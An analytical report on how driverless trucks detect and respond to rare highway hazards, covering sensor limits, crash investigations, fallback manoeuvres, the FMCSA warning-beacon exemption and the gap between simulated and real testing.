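No list of object types can cover everything that falls off a lorry, so a truck can check whether something solid is in its path before trying to identify it. One way to do this is occupancy prediction. If the network marks a block of space above the road as solid, the planner can avoid it without knowing whether it is a mattress or a gearbox. LRS4Fusion learns occupancy prediction from recordings without human labels, so this training can use data from every mile a fleet drives.

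A simpler method is to estimate the road surface and flag anything that sticks up from it. This works well close to the truck, but at 200 metres an error of 0.1° in the estimated slope of the road shifts the estimated surface by 35 cm, enough to hide a tyre fragment or cause a false detection. *Depth and Image Fusion for Road Obstacle Detection Using Stereo Camera* (2025) combines distances from a pair of cameras with a separate search of the image, and uses an earlier recording of the same road without obstacles. It is meant for monitoring roads and car parks, where the background doesn't change. A truck would have to match its view to a stored map while travelling at 29 metres a second.

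*A2RL Vmax* describes a common method in autonomous racing that detects other cars by their motion rather than their shape. The method deletes all stationary points from the lidar data and treats the rest as cars. This works on an empty track, but on a highway it would delete broken-down cars and debris.

In anomaly detection, a network learns what normal road scenes contain and marks whatever doesn't fit. Most test sets for this task consist of camera images. *STU* adds one based on lidar, which can measure the distance to the unfamiliar object.

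All of these methods still depend on the sensors. Lidar can show that road is clear only where a beam has crossed it. With a lidar 3 metres above the ground and beams 0.3° apart, one beam might meet the road at 174 metres and the next at 249. A tyre fragment at 200 metres would be beyond the first beam and under the second. The system should record that space as unknown rather than empty, but at long range so much of the road is unknown that a truck can't slow down for all of it.

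A carrier bag, a cloud of spray and a concrete block can all occupy a similar volume, but a truck should drive through the first two. To tell them apart, the system has to recognise them or measure something else, such as whether the object moves in the wind. Adding a general obstacle detector helps the system detect more strange objects, but the truck will also brake for more harmless ones unless the software can rule those out.

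## Which rare situations defeat hazard detection?

Driverless cars in the United States almost never run into the back of another vehicle, and are much more likely to hit debris, a hanging chain, a gate arm or an animal. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorted 1,493 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. Cars with no safety driver struck a vehicle from behind in six of these crashes, and drove into an object, animal, pedestrian or parked vehicle in 106. Because cars are far more common on the road than chains and debris, the difference in how well the systems avoid them is even larger than the difference between these two counts.

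Many of the things self-driving vehicles hit are edge cases, rare situations that a system's designers or training data cover poorly or not at all. The crash data come mainly from city streets, and only 37 of the crashes involved heavy vehicles. But a truck's software also learns from examples, and highways have their own rare situations.

### How a one-in-a-million event becomes routine

Suppose that a truck comes across a person lying in its lane once in a million miles. A human driver who covers 100,000 miles a year would see this about three times in a 30-year career. For a fleet that has driven m miles, the chance of having met it at least once is

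P = 1 − e^(−m/1,000,000)

Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they had about a 36% chance of encountering a hazard that occurs on average once every million miles, so they could easily never have encountered one.

That changes quickly as the fleet grows. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's supplier Roush is due to raise production to 1,000 trucks in 2027. If 1,000 trucks each drive 200,000 miles a year, which is plausible when no driver has to stop to sleep, they will come across a person in the lane 200 times a year. A system that handles 99% of these encounters correctly would still fail twice a year.

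This is also only one kind of event. If there are 500 kinds, each as rare as this one, a truck meets one of them every 2,000 miles on average, or about once in nine trips between Dallas and Houston. Five hundred is a modest number, because ordinary conditions can be dangerous in combination. Twenty conditions, such as a low sun, a wet road or a white trailer, form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Aurora's *Stories from the Road* acknowledges that the company expects its trucks to meet debris, sideswipes and aggressive drivers more often as it expands.

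### What goes wrong

Some hazards are hard to sense, such as a tyre fragment or, worse, a person lying down. At 250 metres, a person whose body rises 25 cm above the road would be about four pixels tall in the full image from Ghilotti and colleagues' research truck. The body would be about 28 pixels wide if it lay across the lane, but only about eight if it lay along it. Lidar lines 0.3° apart would cross it in roughly one scan out of five. Training data is also scarce. Aurora sorts the pedestrians its trucks encounter by posture and by how close they are to the lane. It had no examples from public roads of the rarest combinations, so it has to stage them on test tracks.

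Thin objects are also hard to detect. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, breaks down the 106 forward collisions of driverless cars. Debris accounts for 17%, chains, cables and ropes for 12%, and automatic gate arms for 10%. A chain can hang between two lidar lines and cover only a pixel or two in the camera image. Trucks have to pass through gates at freight terminals, and on the highway they may meet a loose cargo strap or a fallen power line.

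Not all of these collisions were failures to detect. In February 2026 a Waymo car in Austin drove over a flat piece of wood at 20 mph, according to a copy of the crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The software may have missed the wood or, as a human driver might, classified it as low enough to drive over. That classification can be wrong. In one crash that Espeland quotes, debris lodged in a driverless car's wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on.

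Other hazards are easy to sense but hard to recognise. An overturned trailer can block a whole lane and return plenty of laser light, but the network learned to recognise trailers from their doors and tail lights, not from a roof or a row of axles. Unusual loads cause a similar problem. If the software draws its box around a trailer and leaves out the last 15 metres of the wind turbine blade on it, a truck following at 65 mph has half a second less to react than the software calculates. Software that reports solid objects without classifying them should help most with these hazards.

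Other scenes mislead the system because the sensors return a strong signal that fits the wrong explanation. An overhead sign can look like a stopped car on radar. A polished steel tanker can act as a mirror, reflecting the lidar beam onto another object, so the lidar records a point well behind the tanker and nothing where the tanker is. Smoke can look solid when the road is clear, or hide a car that has stopped inside it. A different type of sensor might fix these errors, such as radar that can detect a car through the smoke, but a more powerful sensor of the same type won't.

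Finally, a truck can detect every object ahead and still misinterpret the situation. At a crash scene, a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. Aurora's planner has a fixed rule to stop at red lights, so it needs another rule that gives the officer priority over the light, and the perception software has to distinguish an officer's signal from a bystander's wave. In a work zone, cones may close a lane that the map shows as open.

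Wrong-way drivers are especially difficult to handle. An FMCW lidar measures the oncoming car's speed in a single scan, but the prediction software was trained on data from roads where almost everyone drives in the right direction. The planner also has no obviously safe choice, since a truck that stops in its lane is still in the car's path. Lu and colleagues attribute 13 of the 53 serious truck crashes they studied to other road users, including a wrong-way driver in New York in June 2025.

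Fong thinks vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, will help with edge cases but are still too slow to use in real time. The article Fong links to support this is from March 2025, which is old for this field. Speed also matters less for some edge cases than for others. If a model takes two seconds to produce a result, a truck at 65 mph travels 58 metres in that time. That delay is far too long for a tyre first detected at 150 metres, but acceptable for the flashing lights of a crash scene a kilometre away.

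### Known and unknown dangers

The engineering standard ISO 21448 covers dangers like these. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means avoiding harm from the limits of a system that is working as designed. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a computer crash.

The central idea in SOTIF is the triggering condition, a circumstance that makes a system behave dangerously even though no part of it is broken. The triggering condition is different from the hazard on the road. If a radar system ignores a stopped car because there is a bridge behind it, the car is the hazard and the bridge is the triggering condition. The system might respond correctly to the same car on an open road.

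The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely. Aurora gives an example of each:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a disabled vehicle on the shoulder | Area 2: an icy road |
| Unknown | Area 4: a helicopter landing on the highway | Area 3: windmill blades on a trailer, if the developer had never thought of such a load |

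Developers try to find unknown dangers, and then to make known ones safe by changing the system or limiting where it operates. Aurora keeps its trucks off icy roads, but this works only if the forecast is right for the whole route. The restriction does not make a truck any better at driving on ice if it reaches a frozen bridge 200 miles into a trip.

Aurora's two examples of unknown scenarios, windmill blades and a helicopter, became known as soon as somebody thought of them. Aurora concedes that a true example is hard to come up with, and says its trucks have met windmill blades and can respond to them. The only way to confirm that the helicopter scenario is safe is to test it, which also makes it known, so calling a scenario "unknown and safe" is always a prediction.

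Developers look for unknown dangers by brainstorming, driving, and studying crashes. For scenarios its trucks have never encountered, Aurora starts from NHTSA's catalogue of crash types, which is based on police reports about human drivers. The catalogue is a sensible source for collisions between vehicles, but it won't include situations that are easy for people and hard for software. For example, software might brake hard for a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van, but human drivers don't, so police reports don't cover this situation.

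### Can a developer know that few dangers remain?

Fixing the problems a truck meets while driving helps only partly, because the benefit depends on how rare the remaining ones are. For example, a truck might meet something strange every 1,000 miles on average on each of two road networks. The first network has 1,000 kinds of strange event, each occurring once in a million miles, while the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A developer drives 10 million miles on each network and fixes every problem it meets.

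If there are K kinds of event, each with a chance p per mile, then after M miles the rate at which new kinds still turn up is

r = K·p·e^(−pM)

The developer now meets a new kind of situation about once in 22 million miles on the first network, so the work there is practically finished. On the second network, it still meets one every 1,105 miles, and ten million miles of driving and fixing problems have achieved almost nothing, although the two networks seemed equally strange at the start.

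A developer can find out which network is closer to its own. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, gives the rate of new kinds as

r ≈ n₁/M

where n₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once. After 10 million miles on the first network, nearly every kind has appeared several times and n₁ is close to zero. On the second, n₁ is about 9,000, which correctly predicts a new kind every 1,100 miles or so.

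A developer could therefore publish real evidence that new kinds of event are becoming rarer, but the estimate has serious weaknesses. Somebody has to decide whether an overturned tanker and an overturned flatbed are one kind of event or two. A new route or season brings kinds of event that can't be predicted from the old miles. The count also includes only events that someone noticed, so if a truck fails to detect a tyre fragment and happens to pass over it, there may be nothing in the log. Even a perfect count would predict only how often new kinds of event will turn up, not how many of them will be dangerous.

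### What failed in real incidents

The best-known crash of a self-driving truck happened on 6 April 2022, when a truck run by the developer TuSimple swerved left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier, despite a safety driver's attempt to steer it back. No one was injured. The crash was not mainly a perception failure. According to an internal company report, described in The Verge's *TuSimple reportedly tried to pass off a self-driving truck crash* (2022), the system had carried out a left-turn command that was 2.5 minutes old, long enough for a truck at 65 mph to cover 2.7 miles.

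TuSimple blamed this on human error because two operators had re-engaged the system without completing all the steps, Transport Topics' *TuSimple Cleared by FMCSA Over 2022 Arizona Incident* reports. That is a weak excuse, because the software should have erased the old command. A simple check on each command's age would have stopped the truck from executing it, whereas better sensors would have made no difference. TuSimple later accepted that its computer system was partly to blame. The federal truck safety agency closed its investigation without a penalty, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*.

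Other drivers caused two other truck crashes. *Behind the scenes of Waymo’s worst automated truck crash* describes how a truck moved into the lane of a Waymo truck in Texas in May 2022 and forced it off the road, injuring the safety driver. Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe* shows a vehicle veering into an Aurora truck between Fort Worth and El Paso at more than 65 mph. Aurora says its system detected the vehicle and planned to move onto the shoulder, but the vehicle still hit the trailer.

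Trucks may miss hazards more often than these three crashes suggest, because all three trucks had a person on board whose job was to step in before a missed hazard became a crash. Misses would therefore mostly show up as interventions. The driverless record is short. Aurora reported no collisions attributed to its system in more than 370,000 driverless miles by April 2026, but Aurora made that attribution itself, and over that distance its trucks had probably not met most hazards that occur once in a million miles. NHTSA's published breakdown doesn't give the causes of the 37 heavy-vehicle crashes.

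Investigations of car crashes give more detail about perception. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, a list from the US National Transportation Safety Board, includes the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software failed to recognise and track her correctly. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the sensors first detected her, the car was doing about 44 mph and was roughly 110 metres away. Even a loaded truck could have stopped from that speed in about 78 metres on a dry road.

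In other cases, the cause is still unclear. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up children. The car may have misread the bus's signals, or detected them and made the wrong decision. The NTSB still listed the investigation as open in April.

In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es on driver assistance hit stationary cars at night on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both Fords were traveling at more than 70 mph, and neither braked. Ford had designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph because the sensors might misidentify a sign or an overpass as a car at long range. The separate emergency braking system could still act at that speed, but only if the radar and camera together detected an obstacle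 with high confidence.

The NTSB mainly blamed the drivers, who were distracted and, in Philadelphia, also impaired by alcohol. They were supposed to compensate for this weakness, but a driverless truck has no driver to do so.

In both crashes, the car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments before. A swerve like that would be dangerous for a truck following behind, even with perfect software. A truck following three seconds behind another trailer at 65 mph is 87 metres back. If that trailer clears the lane when its tail is 30 metres from a stopped car, the car comes into view at 117 metres. A loaded truck needs 149 metres to stop on a dry road, so unless it can change lanes, it will hit the car at about 36 mph.

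## What does the truck do when it cannot see or is not sure?

When a driverless truck can no longer drive safely, it slows down and tries to leave the highway at a suitable exit, or else parks on the shoulder. This fallback suits problems the truck can detect, such as a dirty lens or a failed computer. It can't help when the software misses a hazard without detecting anything wrong. Parking on the shoulder can also leave a loaded trailer beside fast traffic.

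### From a fault to a stop

Aurora's trucks constantly check their sensors, computers and other parts for faults. When a check fails, the fault management software determines what still works and selects a response that engineers have set in advance. The software can also prevent a truck from starting to drive itself, and it handles signs of a hacking attempt.

If a sensor gets dirty, the truck first tries to clean it. If that doesn't restore the view, the truck slows down. If the view is still too poor, the truck pulls over and contacts a remote assistance specialist. Engineers call pulling over in this way a minimal risk manoeuvre, because it brings the truck to its minimal risk condition.

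Aurora's first choice of stopping place is a "preferred pullover", a spot on a frontage road just off the highway. If the fault clears on the way there, the truck continues its trip. If it clears only after the truck has stopped, a specialist has to approve the truck's return to the route.

How far a truck should drive with a fault depends on what has failed. Suppose it loses one of two computers, and the other fails on average once in 100,000 hours. The chance that the second computer also fails during a ten-minute drive to the next exit is 1 in 600,000, so driving there is probably safer than stopping on the shoulder. Driving on is riskier for a truck that has lost its forward lidar, because on every extra mile it may meet something that its other sensors can't detect in time. Aurora describes the process but doesn't say how far a truck may go with each kind of fault.

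If every forward sensor failed at once, the truck would have to stop within the stretch of road it had last measured. If that stretch was 250 metres long, the truck would have room to stop from 65 mph on a dry road. But it couldn't detect a car that cut in front of it, and moving onto the shoulder without forward sensors might be riskier than stopping in the lane.

### What can remote assistants do?

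Aurora staffs its Command Center whenever its trucks are on the road. The specialists there can view a truck's sensor feeds, suggest a way past an unusual road closure or speak to the police. They can't drive the truck, and it follows a suggestion only if its own software finds the suggestion safe. That check protects against a specialist's mistake, but not against hazards the software has missed. If the software hasn't detected a fallen power line, for example, it will treat a path through the line as safe.

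Remote help is also too slow for an emergency. Suppose the video takes half a second to arrive, and a specialist who was busy with another truck needs five seconds to understand the scene. At 65 mph the truck travels 160 metres in that time, which is more than its stopping distance on a dry road. A hazard that the truck's system has missed also won't trigger a request for help.

Because the truck drives itself, losing the connection doesn't immediately make it unsafe. Aurora duplicates the communication system, but its description of remote assistance doesn't cover what happens if every link fails. A truck that pulled over at each gap in mobile coverage would stop often in west Texas. If it kept driving, it couldn't get remote help if something else went wrong. A truck already waiting for remote clearance would be stuck.

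Too many requests for remote help can have much the same effect as a lost connection. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for remote confirmation first, and the backlog left cars blocking streets. On a highway, a dust storm that stopped dozens of trucks at once could overload a control centre in the same way.

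### What do the backups cover?

Aurora duplicates the steering, brakes, computing, communication and energy storage, along with the systems that manage power and motion. Steering needs the fastest backup because it has no built-in safe state. A truck's air brakes have a crude one, because air pressure holds back powerful springs that apply the brakes if the pressure leaks away. A truck 2.6 metres wide has about 55 cm to spare on each side of a normal lane. If the steering freezes while the truck is pointing one degree off course at 65 mph, it crosses the line in about a second.

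Backup power doesn't have to be as quick, but it has to last until the truck has stopped. Braking gently to a stop from 65 mph takes about 20 seconds, and reaching an exit may take several minutes.

Two copies of a part are much less reliable if one cause can disable both than if they fail independently. Suppose each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if just 1% of failures come from a shared cause, such as a coolant leak, both computers fail once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Aurora says there is a "very small risk" of a shared cause disabling its backups together, but gives no figure.

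Almost every failure in perception software would also occur on a backup computer running the same software, because two computers that run the same neural network on the same images make the same mistakes. In the TuSimple crash, the truck carried out an outdated steering command, and a second copy of the software would probably have done so too.

A backup can cover the main system's blind spots only if it works differently. For example, it can check the planned path against the raw lidar points without trying to recognise anything.

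### What if the truck doesn't detect the problem?

A health check can detect that a camera has stopped sending images, but if every working sensor misses a tyre on the road, the fallback doesn't start.

Developers can try to make the software estimate its own uncertainty. One method is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The outputs usually match on familiar scenes and often differ on strange ones, and the truck can slow down when they differ. But the networks were all trained on the same data, so they can all give the same wrong answer.

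Suppose, using invented numbers, that a truck has a dangerous fault once every 10,000 miles and its software misses a dangerous object once every million miles. Its monitoring catches 99.99% of the faults but only 10% of the misses. An undetected fault then occurs once every 100 million miles, and an undetected miss once every 1.1 million. More backups and smoother pullovers would barely reduce the remaining danger in this truck, because undetected misses are far more common than undetected faults.

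A misjudgement can also make the fallback dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road and dragged her about 6 metres.

Aurora designs its trucks to detect an impact, alert a specialist and immobilise themselves once they have stopped completely. That should prevent a second movement like the robotaxi's, provided the truck detects the impact. Detection is harder for a truck than for a car, because hitting an 80 kg person slows a fully loaded truck by only about 0.2%.

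### How dangerous is a stopped truck?

The right-hand shoulder of an interstate is normally about 3 metres wide. A truck parked on it has less than half a metre to spare, so a driver who drifts slightly out of the lane can hit the trailer at full speed. Some bridges and work zones have no usable shoulder, so a truck that can't reach an exit has to stop in the lane.

Stopping is especially awkward in a dust storm, when Aurora's trucks may pull over and wait. Arizona's transport department tells drivers to pull well off the road and switch off all their lights, including hazard flashers, because other drivers may follow them and crash into the parked vehicle. However, federal rules require a stopped truck to keep its flashers on. Human truck drivers face the same conflict, but they can judge how far from the road to park.

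### The dispute over warning triangles

Federal rules also require the driver of a stopped truck to set out three reflective triangles, or six burning flares, within ten minutes, which a truck with no one in the cab can't do. On a divided highway, two of the triangles go 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. Near a bend or the top of a hill, one can go up to 500 feet back to warn approaching drivers before they can see the truck.

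Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked for an exemption that would let every company with Level 4 trucks use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) refused in December 2024 and gave its reasons in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024).

The companies had submitted two studies. In the first, which Waymo paid for, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a test track. The institute concluded that the drivers preferred the beacons, but eight out of ten of those who said which device was better for signalling a stopped truck chose the triangles. On a bend in daylight, 12 out of 12 drivers detected the truck with triangles and only 9 out of 12 detected it with beacons. FMCSA treated the beacon result as significantly worse. The numbers are too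 small to establish that, because if the two devices worked equally well, all three misses would occur with the beacons about 11% of the time.

For the second study, Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles responded. The overall response rate was 2.75% higher with beacons, but triangles did better in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. Aurora tested each device for only eight minutes per combination, or about 64 minutes of beacon data in all.

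The most serious flaw is that neither study tested a stopped truck with no warning device, so drivers may have been reacting only to the truck. In that case, beacons and triangles would get similar results even if neither helped. People switched on the beacons in both studies, so the results don't show whether an automated truck would do so promptly.

The beacons' position is another disadvantage. They sit roughly 18 metres ahead of the back of the trailer, while the farthest triangle stands 61 metres behind it. To give the same warning, the beacons must be visible from about 80 metres farther away, a distance a car at 70 mph covers in 2.5 seconds.

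Twenty-five public comments were in favour, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. The Amalgamated Transit Union pointed out that the companies had no data on blind corners, electrical failures or a truck lying on its side. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of unions, argued that bends and hills can hide cab lights from approaching traffic. The Truck Safety Coalition and two allied groups objected that there were no performance standards for automated trucks. Other critics expected drivers to get used to flashing lights and ignore them.

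The companies replied that the beacons sit high on the cab, can draw on two power supplies and start flashing immediately, while triangles can take ten minutes to put out. The speed is an advantage because a stopped truck has only its flashers to warn traffic until the triangles are out. FMCSA noted that the companies offered no further evidence for their replies. It also gave little weight to their argument that beacons spare drivers a dangerous walk along the road, because these trucks would have no driver.

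Aurora challenged the refusal in court in January 2025. FMCSA granted a three-month waiver that October, and Aurora said it would drop the case, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. The agency renewed the waiver three times. The latest renewal, *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), ran until 9 October. Kodiak also used the waiver.

Meanwhile, Aurora applied for a five-year exemption. It resubmitted the two studies and added results from the first waiver period, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). Over those three months, 34 trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and used their beacons for nearly ten hours. Aurora reported no malfunctions and no collisions involving a stopped truck.

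FMCSA's exemption runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. Other companies can use it if they notify the agency and show that they meet the conditions. *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) lists the main terms. The beacons need fixed mounting points, a minimum brightness and backup power, and they must come on within five minutes of a stop. Trucks using them can't carry hazardous materials. Operators must report every year, and within five days of certain crashes.

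The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association objected that the evidence still didn't cover enough kinds of weather, light, traffic and road. FMCSA concluded that the beacons would be at least as safe as triangles, partly because using them doesn't require anyone to walk into traffic. It had discounted that benefit in 2024.

The new terms address several of the agency's earlier complaints, including the vague design and the lack of monitoring, but they don't make up for the missing comparison with an unmarked truck. Ten hours of use adds very little evidence. Even if a vehicle hit a beacon-lit truck once in every 100 hours of standing, there would be about a 90% chance of no collision in ten hours. At the same rate of beacon use, 1,000 trucks each driving 200,000 miles a year would together stand with their beacons on for about 4,000 hours a year and be hit about 40 times.

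## How are hazards tested that almost never occur?

Developers test rare hazards mainly in simulation and stage some on closed tracks. Both methods can show how a truck responds to a hazard that somebody has thought of. Showing in simulation that the truck would detect the hazard in time is harder, because the simulated sensors have to make the same mistakes as real ones.

### Five ways to test for debris

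The simplest test is to replay a recording of a real encounter, such as a truck with a safety observer on board meeting a strip of tyre in its lane. At Aurora, specialists label the debris in the footage, including its type and whether it is moving, and engineers then run new versions of the perception software on the same data. Because the truck eventually got close to the tyre, the engineers can work out where the tyre was in earlier frames and measure how far away each version first detects it.

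Replay is the most trustworthy test of perception because its sensor data is real. But it covers only debris that a truck has met and somebody has noticed, and the recording doesn't change when the new software would drive differently. If the old software changed lanes 200 metres before a tyre and the new version would brake instead, the recording doesn't contain what the sensors would have measured from the truck's new position.

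Engineers can turn a recording of a rare hazard, such as a tyre in the road, into a simulation and vary it. They might move the tyre half a metre or put a car in the next lane. In closed-loop testing, the simulator then works out the consequences of each action the truck takes. Aurora runs such tests with perception and planning together, because a small shift in the estimated position of a distant object can change which side the truck passes it on. The further a variation departs from the recording, the more of the scene the simulator has to generate without recorded data.

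Aurora also builds entirely synthetic scenes, based on NHTSA's catalogue of crash types. Aurora's *Second Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) describes tens of thousands of tests in preparation for imminent collisions and rare road events. In a synthetic test, a tyre can come off the trailer ahead and bounce towards the truck, which nobody would stage on a real road. A test can also bypass the sensors and give the planner a box labelled "debris". That tests whether the truck brakes or steers correctly, but not whether it would have detected the tyre.

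A closed-track test can put a real tyre in the path of a truck with real sensors and brakes. But according to *The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025), scenes take a long time to set up and are hard to repeat exactly, tracks have few props, and some scenes are too dangerous to stage. Urtasun is the founder and chief executive of Waabi, which promotes an alternative called mixed reality testing. A real truck drives round a track while its onboard computer adds virtual debris, people or traffic to the data from its lidar and cameras. Because the truck really brakes, testers can measure its stopping distance. But a simulator generates the laser points on a virtual tyre, so the test can't show whether the lidar would detect a real one at 200 metres.

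Of these tests, only supervised driving can expose the truck to debris that the engineers did not anticipate. Aurora describes a truck near El Paso that came upon a burnt-out trailer partly blocking its lane, an object absent from the system's training. Aurora's software for unclassified objects, the Remainder Explainer, scores how important it is to avoid each object, based on its size, likely material and motion. It gave the trailer a high score, and the truck drove round it. This is one success that Aurora chose to publish, and the company gave no count of failures.

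Even results from the road can depend on simulation. When a person takes over, engineers have to work out what the truck would have done on its own. In 2023, one of Aurora's performance measures counted miles as successful even when the truck had received help, as long as internal analysis, including simulation, found that it hadn't needed any.

### Why is perception harder to simulate than planning?

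*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, reports that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. A planner works from a list of objects with positions and speeds, which a simulator can easily produce. Perception software works from millions of pixels and laser points, and its mistakes depend on details such as how a wet tyre scatters light. Some of the engineers interviewed described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce.

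A simulator with accurate geometry can still greatly overestimate how often a lidar detects a hazard. At 250 metres, a lidar with lines 0.3° apart crosses a 30 cm tyre fragment in about one scan out of four. Suppose the dark rubber returns enough light in only a third of those scans. The real lidar then registers the fragment in one scan out of 12, while a simulator that ignores the lost returns registers it in one out of four. If the software needs two returns within ten scans (one second) to report an object, its chance of reporting the fragment in that second is 76% in the simulator but only 20% on the road.

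*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false confidence" for cases where a system passes a test in simulation but would fail on the road. A simulator can also produce false alarms, failures that wouldn't happen on the road, and engineers then waste time fixing them.

A truck developer needs a simulator that reproduces the sensors on its own truck, including their faults, not just one whose images look real to a person. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares a detector's performance on simulated data and on the real recordings in nuScenes. Performance dropped between the two, and the difference in sensor data mattered more than the difference in surroundings. Similar drops occur between two sets of real recordings made with different sensors.

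### How well do simulators match real driving?

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real tests. Although 94% of the studies reported some measurement or validation, only 61 used more than one type of measure, such as both sensor data and driving behaviour. A study that checks only the images can't show whether the vehicle would brake at the same point in reality.

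*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares four ways of testing driving software: full simulation, a real vehicle linked to a simulated world, mixed reality and real-world tests. The first two simplified the vehicle's motion and sensing, while mixed reality made perception more realistic. Some failures appeared in one kind of test but not in another, so a developer can't assume that software that passes one will pass the others.

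The most direct way to check a simulator is to drive a real scene, rebuild it in the simulator and compare the two paths. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) does this for 50 clips in which the test vehicle follows another vehicle or is cut off by one, and concludes that its simulated sensor data is good enough to run the onboard perception software. But nearby vehicles are among the easiest things to detect, so this is little evidence of how well the simulation works for distant debris.

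Waabi makes a bolder claim for its simulator, Waabi World. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a score of 99.7%, using the formula

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

The distance is the gap between the truck's real and simulated paths. Urtasun makes a good case for comparing individual drives instead of overall statistics. A truck might brake hard as often in the simulator as on the road, but for different reasons, such as imaginary pedestrians in the simulator and pieces of tyre on the road.

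The score itself is less informative. Urtasun doesn't define what the distance is relative to. If it is the length of the drive, then 0.3% of a 20-second run at 65 mph is about 1.7 metres, nearly half a lane. The five published examples are ordinary lane changes, merges and an exit. An average also hides rare failures. If the simulator got one drive in 1,000 completely wrong, the score would fall only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

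This kind of check also needs a real drive to compare with, and the rarest hazards have none. A developer can partly make up for this by staging a hazard on a track, such as a tyre in the lane, then simulating the same scene and comparing the distances at which the software first detects the tyre.

### Simulators that generate the scene

Newer simulators use neural networks to produce sensor data. Some reconstruct a recorded scene in three dimensions, so engineers can view it from a slightly different position. Others, called generative world models, learn from large amounts of video and create new scenes.

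*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a generative model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. The model takes one image, a text description and a map with boxes for the traffic, and produces camera video that responds to the simulated car's actions. NVIDIA compared it with NuRec, its own reconstruction-based simulator, by running four versions of driving software through 501 scenes in each. The four versions ranked in the same order by number of incidents in both simulators. When the simulated car strayed from the recorded route, NuRec's video deteriorated quickly, while OmniDreams' deteriorated much less.

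NVIDIA overstates the result when it calls the matching order direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world, because the comparison was between two simulators. Three of the four versions were the same software with different numbers of cameras, so their order was easy to predict. Ranking systems correctly is also much easier than measuring how often one will crash.

To test for debris, an engineer can edit an unusual object into the first image and use the video model OmniDreams to generate the rest of the video. There is no recording to check the result against, though it may be plausible. The model produces only camera images, which are 1,280 pixels wide. At that resolution, and with the field of view of the cameras on Ghilotti and colleagues' research truck, a 30 cm tyre fragment 250 metres away would be less than two pixels wide.

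Waymo also has a world model, which it says can simulate tornadoes and wandering elephants. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University objects, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, says that using simulated data to both build and validate these models will lead to deaths. In response, Waymo cited its robotaxis' safety record and Waabi cited its realism score.

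The safety record covers only situations the cars have met, so it doesn't show that a simulated elephant reflects laser light as a real one does. Koopman's question has a good answer for scenes that people can record or stage, but not for scenes they can't, which is where world models are most attractive.

### Aurora's re-created crashes

For its best-known simulation study, Aurora examined 32 fatal collisions involving human-driven trucks between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. Aurora judged that its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash in 29 of them. It re-created those 29 in simulation and concluded that its system would have prevented them all.

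Aurora's own team ran the simulations using the available crash data, according to Beuse's *Preventing fatal collisions* (2023). The team also varied details such as the vehicles' speeds and positions. Beuse reports "consistently strong performance" but gives no figures. Axios reported the result in *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023), but no outside group appears to have repeated the simulations.

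The main uncertainty is what Aurora assumed about detection. Beuse credits the truck's powerful sensors, but Aurora's accounts don't give the distances at which the simulated truck detected other vehicles. They also don't make clear whether the simulator generated sensor data or gave the planner every road user's position. If the simulated truck detects a stopped car at 300 metres while doing 65 mph on a dry road, it can stop with about 150 metres to spare. If the real system didn't recognise the car until it was 120 metres away, the truck would hit it at about 34 mph.

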